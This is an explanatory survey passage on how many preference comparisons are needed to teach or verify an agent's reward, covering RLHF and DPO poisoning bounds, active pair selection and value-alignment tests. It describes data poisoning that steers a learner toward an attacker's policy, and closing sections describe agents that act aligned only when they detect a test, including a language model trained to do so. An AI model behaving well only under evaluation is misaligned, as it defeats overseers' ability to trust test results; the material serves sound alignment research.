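A teacher may care more about the learner's behaviour than its weights. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) counts the synthetic comparisons needed to bring a learner within a set distance of a target policy. It covers two common training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model and then train the policy to earn a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the policy's own probabilities to fit the comparisons.

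For RLHF with such a penalty and no other data, the number of comparisons is at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{\lambda\|\omega\|^2}{0.2785}\right\rceil,$$

where ω is a set of reward weights under which the target policy is best. This is the formula of Liu and Zhu, on whose proof the result builds. Without the penalty, the target action has to beat the alternatives by some margin in every state. The upper bound then grows with the square of the margin and with the number of states times the number of actions. It also grows if the target policy's average features are hard to tell apart from those of policies that differ in a single state.

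For DPO, what counts is how far the target policy's parameters θ are from the reference policy's parameters θ₀. If the learner may end up at a distance r from the target, the count is

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.2785}\left(\|\theta - \theta_0\| - r\right)^2,$$

rounded up to an even number. With λ = 0.1, a distance of 5 and r = 0.5, this is eight comparisons. Upper and lower bounds both have this form, but they hold for different values of r. The further the target is from the reference policy, the more comparisons DPO tends to need relative to RLHF.

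Existing data can greatly raise these counts, since every comparison the learner already has may push it away from the target. In the RLHF example with ‖ω‖ = 5 and λ = 0.1, the upper bound is nine with no existing data, but about 36,000 with 1,000 existing comparisons if each trajectory is a single response. The larger figure covers the worst case, and the teacher doesn't have to add any comparisons if the existing data already lead the learner to the target.

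Nika and colleagues wrote about attackers who plant false comparisons in a dataset, but the theorems don't depend on the teacher's motives. If nine comparisons are enough to teach a good policy, nine are also enough to teach a bad one whose reward weights have the same length. Raising λ makes both harder. The bounds assume that the teacher knows exactly how the learner works and can find two responses with any desired feature difference. With real text this is possible only approximately, so both a helpful teacher and an attacker will probably need more comparisons.

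### Replacing an infinite class with a covering

Formulas for the number of random pairs needed often contain ln|C|, where |C| is the number of candidate reward functions. This term is infinite if the weights can take any value. The usual remedy is to replace the class with a finite *ε-net*, a set of reward functions chosen so that every function in the class is within ε of at least one of them on every outcome. The *covering number* N(ε) is the size of the smallest such set.

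*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) shows that the logarithm of the covering number is of order SA ln(1/ε) for tables that list a separate reward between 0 and 1 for each of S states and A actions. For example, a table with 100 entries needs ten possible values per entry to be accurate to within 0.05. There are 10^100 such tables, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 230. Accuracy to within 0.005 doubles the logarithm to about 461.

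This works well with Bradley–Terry answers. If every reward is off by at most 0.05, the difference between two rewards is off by at most 0.1, and the predicted probability of an answer is off by at most 0.025. A learner therefore needs on the order of (230 + ln(1/δ))/0.01 random comparisons to predict these probabilities with a mean squared error of 0.01, or about 23,000 for 95% confidence, ignoring constants. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) uses covering numbers for preference-based reinforcement learning, while *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a related count of pairs of functions that bound each predicted probability from below and above.

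A covering is less suitable for strict elimination. The true reward is usually not in the net, and its nearest neighbour in the net may rank two almost equally good outcomes in the opposite order. A few such comparisons could eliminate every member of the net.

The count is too large to be useful for a whole language model, because the logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable weights, which may be in the billions. The count is more informative if developers keep the network fixed and fit only its last layer, as Zhu and colleagues assume. With 4,096 features, a feature vector of length at most 1, and a weight vector of length at most 5, the logarithm of the size of a net accurate to within 0.1 is at most about 19,000.

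A learner can also skip comparisons whose answers it can already predict. Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, describe a learner that asks a human to compare a new trajectory with a fixed one only when the reward functions that fit the earlier answers disagree noticeably about the difference in reward. The number of human answers grows with the square of the *eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest list of trajectories in which no reward can be predicted from the earlier ones. For linear rewards, this dimension is about d, the number of features. The number of answers doesn't depend on how many trajectories the agent tries. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also has a bound of order d²/ε² human answers for linear rewards, where ε is the permitted loss of reward.

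Wang and colleagues allow only trajectories that the agent has produced, so it matters which outcomes the agent reaches. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes a proof by Foster and colleagues in which the starting policy almost never takes the best action. If it takes that action once in 10,000 attempts, a learner needs about 10,000 samples to see it once. For data collected in advance, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves an error bound whose main term is proportional to H²√(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons, H is the length of a trajectory, and C grows as the data cover less of what the best policy does. By this bound, trajectories twice as long need 16 times as many comparisons for the same error.

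### Choosing which responses to compare

A language model can easily write many responses to a prompt, so developers can choose which pairs of responses to label. Zhao and Jun choose pairs that make the reward model predict answers correctly, but they leave open how much this improves the language model trained with that reward model. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) judge a choice of pairs by how well the final language model performs.

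Their method fixes the share of comparisons that each pair receives before anyone labels anything. It uses two matrices. I describes how strongly the model's behaviour depends on each direction of its parameters, and Σ describes how well the chosen pairs test each direction. Upper and lower bounds on what the final model loses, compared with the best model, are both proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\right),$$

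where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose there are two parameters, errors in the first matter nine times as much, and each pair tests one of them. If a share p of the comparisons tests the first, the expression is (9/p + 1/(1 − p))/n. An even split gives 20/n, while p = 3/4 gives 16/n, so the better split needs a fifth fewer comparisons for the same result.

The best shares depend on the parameters that training is supposed to find. Han and colleagues therefore use the starting model's parameters instead, and in simulations this worked almost as well as using the correct ones. Uniformly random pairs did worse with small budgets, and choosing responses in proportion to the starting model's probabilities did worst.

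They also tested the method on real language models. In one experiment, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from 175 comparisons. The method chose either 175 of 1,000 prompts, or one pair out of eight responses to each of 175 prompts. In both cases the model earned more reward for a given amount of drift from its starting point than with arbitrarily chosen pairs. In another experiment, the method chose 50% or 60% of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. An automated judge preferred the resulting model's responses more often than those of a model trained on equally many arbitrary comparisons. Both experiments used equal numbers of chosen and arbitrary comparisons, so they don't show how many arbitrary comparisons would have matched the chosen ones.

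Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, measured directly how many comparisons active selection saves. Thirty models answered each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the responses, and a large language model judged them. With the two rules the researchers proposed, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave a better DPO model than 60,000 random ones. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen comparisons to match the full dataset without active selection. The table shows the gains in benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, from training on the complete datasets.

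| Rule for picking two responses | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be good (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One likely to be good, one likely to be poor (DRTS, new) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB, new) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's response over a small model's, without a judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

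Older selection rules, which look for the best response or for the least certain answer, did worse than random pairs for DPO. Melikidze and colleagues found that rules that seek out good responses often compare two strong ones, from which the model learns little. The rule in the last row uses no judgments and still gives the best DPO score, so a high DPO score doesn't show that the comparisons identified anyone's reward function. The reward-model column is a better guide to that, and there the same rule does far worse than random pairs.

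Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a larger saving for RLHF. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their system at Google DeepMind matched standard training on 200,000. The system also updates the reward model and the language model as labels arrive, estimates its own uncertainty, and adds a small positive nudge to the training signal, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold saving, with a million labels matching standard training on a billion.

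In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters on the models' own latest responses. Their selection rule picked prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large gap in the reward implied by the model's probabilities. The rule had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, although each round took about 20 times as long. It helped the small model Gemma-2B in training for harmlessness. With two of the judges, random selection lowered that model's general benchmark scores by about 10 and 12 points on average, because some runs collapsed, while the selection rule left them almost unchanged.

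The menus may explain much of the difference between these results. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models of very different quality, whereas Oh and colleagues chose among responses from a single model, which probably differed less in quality. A planner can test a selection rule on the actual menu by labelling a few hundred pairs that the rule picks and the same number of random pairs, then fitting a reward model to each set and comparing the two models' predictions on a third set of random pairs.

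## Testing whether an agent already has the intended reward

Someone who buys a finished robot wants to check whether the reward function it already has is the right one, rather than teach it a new one. The tester knows the intended reward, the agent supplies the answers, and the result is only a pass or a fail. *Value Alignment Verification*, by Brown, Schneider and colleagues, sets out this problem and compares it to a driver's test, in which a few well-chosen tasks stand in for years of driving.

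### A teaching set doubles as a test

Suppose the agent's reward is among the candidates and the agent answers truthfully. The tester asks the agent to compare the pairs in a teaching set for the intended reward. If every answer matches the intended reward, all other candidates are ruled out, so the agent must have it. A single mismatch shows that the agent has a different reward, and the tester can stop.

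The questions in a test must form a teaching set for the target reward. Otherwise some rival reward would agree with the target on every question, and an agent with that rival reward would pass. Choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers doesn't shorten the test, because a passing agent gives only the answers the tester already expected. The shortest test for a target is therefore as long as its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension is the largest of these lengths over all targets.

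In the five-reward example, the tester must ask about all four single pairs to certify that an agent has R0. If the agent has R3 instead, comparing a3 with b3 shows the tester that it does not have R0. A tester who asks in random order needs 2.5 questions on average to find this out. To certify that an agent has R3, the tester needs only the comparison of a3 with b3.

Recursive teaching lowered the count for R0 to one comparison, but it doesn't shorten this test. It worked for R0 because the learner could infer something about the target from a helpful teacher's choice of pair. Here the tester chooses the pairs, so nothing about the agent can be inferred from the choice.

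Testing can be much cheaper than learning the agent's reward from scratch, as the classes from earlier sections show.

| Class | Testing for the hardest target | Learning by asking, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Five rewards, single pairs | 4 | 4 |
| Two features, 100 pairs | 2 | 8 |
| Rankings of ten items | 9 | 22 |
| Acceptable rectangles, 20 levels per setting | 6 | at least 399 |

Failing an agent for one wrong answer is strict if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. An agent with R0 that answers each question correctly 95% of the time fails the four-question test 19% of the time. An agent with R3 and the same error rate passes 4% of the time. The tester can reduce both risks by repeating questions, as with noisy human answers.

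### What the agent has to get right

Brown and colleagues define alignment by behaviour. An agent is *ε-value aligned* in an environment if, from every state, its policy earns at most ε less than the best policy, measured by the human's reward. Exact alignment means ε is zero.

Tolerating some loss can reduce the number of questions to zero. Certifying R0 exactly takes four questions, the most for any target. But if R0 is the true reward, an agent with any of the other four loses only 1, in a single situation, which is the smallest loss for any target. A tester who accepts a loss of 1 per situation therefore doesn't have to ask anything. If R1 is true, an agent with R0 loses 5 in the first situation, so the same tester still needs the one question that certifies R1.

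For exact alignment, the agent's reward may differ from the human's in many ways. The *aligned reward set* contains every reward function whose optimal policies are all optimal for the human too:

$$\mathrm{ARS}(R) = \{R' : \mathrm{OPT}(R') \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R)\}.$$

OPT(R) is the set of optimal policies under R. An agent that prefers one of two routes is still aligned if the human is indifferent between them. But if the agent is indifferent when the human prefers one, it is not aligned, because it might take the wrong route. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so an agent with that reward is aligned only if the human doesn't care what happens.

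When both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, planes through the origin bound this set, as they bound a cell. In every state, each action that is best for the human must earn strictly more than each action that isn't.

Most of these conditions are usually redundant. In the hilly town, where the delivery robot's owner had the weights (3, 1), the feature differences (1, −2) and (−1, 4) showed that a minute was worth between two and four units of energy. Suppose the test environment gives these two conditions plus (1, 1) and (2, −1). The extra two follow from the first two. For example, (1, 1) is 2.5 times the first difference plus 1.5 times the second. The tester can find and drop redundant conditions using the same linear programs that find a cell's teaching set.

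Two questions remain. An agent with the weights (5, 2) values a minute at 2.5 units of energy. Its reward is not the owner's, but it passes because it makes the same choices in this environment. An agent with the weights (1, 1) fails on the first question.

### Four kinds of question

The number of questions depends on what the agent can report. Brown and colleagues prove that an exact test is possible with four kinds of question, if the agent acts optimally for its own reward and shares the human's features. The table gives the counts for d independent features, then for ten features in an environment where each action leads to at most three possible next states.

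| The agent reports | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 | 1 |
| The reward of a state | d | 10 |
| The value of a state or action | d × (1 + number of next states) | 40 |
| Which of two trajectories is better | One per condition left after removing redundant ones | Depends on the environment |

A tester who knows the weights only has to check the conditions. The tester can find the weights by asking for the rewards of d states with independent features and solving a system of linear equations. Asking for values instead takes more questions, because a value includes future rewards. To recover one immediate reward, the tester asks for the value of taking an action, then subtracts the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to.

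The first three methods work out the agent's weights, whereas trajectory preferences check each condition directly. Testing with trajectory preferences may take fewer questions than there are features, or far more. For example, certifying the central weights of the n-sided pyramid takes n questions, even with three features.

Many agents can't report any of these, so a tester can only observe their actions. Brown and colleagues offer heuristic tests for this case, such as watching the agent in states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. A right action is weaker evidence than a right preference, because an indifferent agent may take it by chance. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no amount of observed behaviour can rule out a constant reward, under which every action is equally good. A tester who can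 ask for preferences can rule it out by allowing the answer "equal".

### From an island to a road

Brown and colleagues first illustrated the exact test in a small gridworld, where an agent on an island must reach a goal without entering the water. They could certify an agent with two questions, each about which of two trajectories is better.

That test requires a human who can write the reward down. In a simulated driving task, the researchers avoided this requirement by building the test from preference answers. The answer key can only be as good as those answers. The tester can leave out questions whose expected answer is uncertain or whose two trajectories are almost equally good, then remove redundant ones. One of the resulting tests kept six of 100 questions and still judged every agent correctly.

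A pilot with real people was 72% accurate. Errors in the answer key are a likely reason for the lower figure, since even a few can change the result of a short test. If each of six expected answers came from one human judgment that was 80% accurate, the whole key would be right only 26% of the time. It is therefore worth using the time saved by asking the agent fewer questions to check the key with several people.

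### Two environments for any number of states

An agent that passes a test in one environment may fail in another, where it faces different choices. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially designed environments can certify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function, whatever its actions and transitions.

A construction that Amin and Singh use for learning shows how this is possible. Suppose rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and some other state should be worth 0.6. In the first environment, the agent can stay in that state or take a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state and a 45% chance of the worst. An agent with the right reward stays. The second environment raises the chance of the best state to 65%, so the agent should gamble. An agent that makes both choices values the state at between 0.55 and 0.65. An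 agent that had the best and worst states the wrong way round couldn't make both choices, because raising the chance of the best state would make the gamble less attractive to it. Each environment can offer such a choice in every intermediate state at once, so the number of environments doesn't grow with the number of states.

A learner who doesn't know the agent's reward has to search for it. Amin and Singh's method finds the best and worst states in two knockout tournaments, then narrows the value of every other state by repeated halving. It needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments for d states and a precision of ε. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, the learner needs about 27 environments, while the tester needs two.

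These counts treat everything the agent does in one environment as a single answer. If each choice is counted separately, the test takes about 2,000 choices and the search about 9,000, so the test reduces the number by a factor of four or five. These figures are more useful to a planner who pays for each choice.

Longer tasks also require more precision. If every reward is within 0.01 of the right value, an agent can lose up to 0.02 per step, or 2 over 100 steps, which is twice the difference between the best and worst states.

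Few testers can build such environments. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic for an experimenter to completely control what each action does, and they also study one who can only add walls to a 100-cell maze. Rewards went up to 10, and the best estimate from a single maze was still off by more than 5 in some cell. As a practical alternative, they choose several mazes greedily, each to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

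### When the agent's reward may be outside the class

All these certificates assume that the agent's reward depends only on the human's features. Suppose the delivery robot also gets a reward for going past a certain shop, perhaps because of a flaw in its training. If neither of the two test questions involves a route past the shop, the robot still passes the test, but the result applies only to the pairs tested, and the owner learns nothing about the detours the robot will make.

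A tester who doesn't want to assume anything about the reward can sample requirements instead. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the intended behaviour as a large population of requirements, each with its own measure of loss between 0 and 1, range of situations and highest acceptable average loss. For a delivery robot, one requirement might limit late deliveries on wet days and another might limit near misses at crossings. The tester draws requirements at random, tries the agent in several situations for each, and accepts it only if its average loss on every sampled requirement is within that requirement's limit.

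If more than a share ε of the requirements are violated by a margin above γ, the agent passes with probability at most δ when the tester uses

$$\left\lceil\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil \text{ requirements and } \left\lceil\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\right\rceil \text{ situations for each.}$$

With ε = 5%, γ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the test uses 120 requirements with 35 situations each, or 4,200 trials. Testing a requirement in 35 situations detects a serious violation at least half the time. This is enough because the tester only has to catch one failure, not judge every requirement correctly. If the tester could measure each loss exactly, about 60 requirements would be enough.

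Good agents may still fail the test, because the guarantee only limits how often bad agents pass. For example, an agent whose loss is exactly at the limit for some requirement can exceed that limit in a sample of 35. The guarantee also holds only for an agent that was finalized before the test, so a developer who repairs the agent after a failure needs a fresh sample for the next attempt.

Random sampling also misses rare exceptions. In the five-reward pattern with 1,000 situations, an agent that is wrong in one situation passes a test of 300 random questions 74% of the time, even if that situation matters most. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua can give rare hazards more weight by including more requirements about them, but someone has to think of those hazards first.

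### When the reward has to be inferred, or the agent plans badly

Language models don't have a list of reward weights to report, so in *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred the weights from behaviour. They trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each prompt, they paired the trained model's output with the original model's output and treated the trained model's output as preferred. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to fit these comparisons with a reward that was linear in the model's own text features. They kept a distribution over the weights and updated it in five rounds.

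Their best evidence came from retraining the original model with the inferred reward. The model gamed the first round's reward by producing broken, repetitive text, but rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. For helpfulness, which is harder to capture, the inferred reward scored the trained model's output higher in about 73% of pairs.

Bou and colleagues also report that the distribution over weights narrowed from round to round. This is weaker evidence because, under this model, more comparisons tend to narrow the distribution even if the real objective isn't linear. They acknowledge that linear rewards on fixed features are restrictive for complex behaviour.

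An agent with the right reward can also pass a test of its preferences and still drive badly because it plans poorly. Its reward and its planning can be tested separately. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) checks a reward function before any agent trains on it, by scoring how well its ranking of trajectories matches a person's. In a user study, people who saw this score picked the better reward function 93% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw only the reward functions.

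To assess behaviour, *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a robot estimate how much reward its policy might lose under the human's unknown reward function. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once a high-confidence bound on that loss is low enough. The bound depends on the robot's candidate rewards, so it can be too low if they leave out a feature. Researchers also judge behaviour directly. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) discusses the driver's test, but in its simulations it measures how closely the robot's path follows a human demonstration.

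### When the agent can recognise the test

An agent that answers according to R0 during the test but acts on R3 afterwards passes all four questions. Repeating the questions or adding more of the same kind doesn't expose it, because its answers still match R0's.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a theorem about agents that can detect signs of being tested. If two possible agents behave identically throughout a finite test but differently elsewhere, no analysis of the test results can tell them apart. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that such a pair exists. To show that this assumption is realistic, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit.

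In a made-up gridworld from the same work, blue guardrails line a bridge over lava in all 1,000 test layouts but are there only half the time in actual use. An agent that takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise passes every test. It could do so without intending to deceive, if it had merely learned to rely on the guardrails.

The tester can reduce this problem by making the test look like normal use. Santos-Grueiro proves that an agent's behaviour can differ between the two only to the extent that the signs available to it let it tell them apart. In the guardrail example, the bound limits the difference in the probability of any action to 66 percentage points, and a direct calculation lowers this to 50. If guardrails were present 95% of the time in actual use, the direct calculation would give a limit of five points. A tester can estimate such a limit by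 measuring how well a program distinguishes test situations from real ones, although the agent may notice signs that the program misses.
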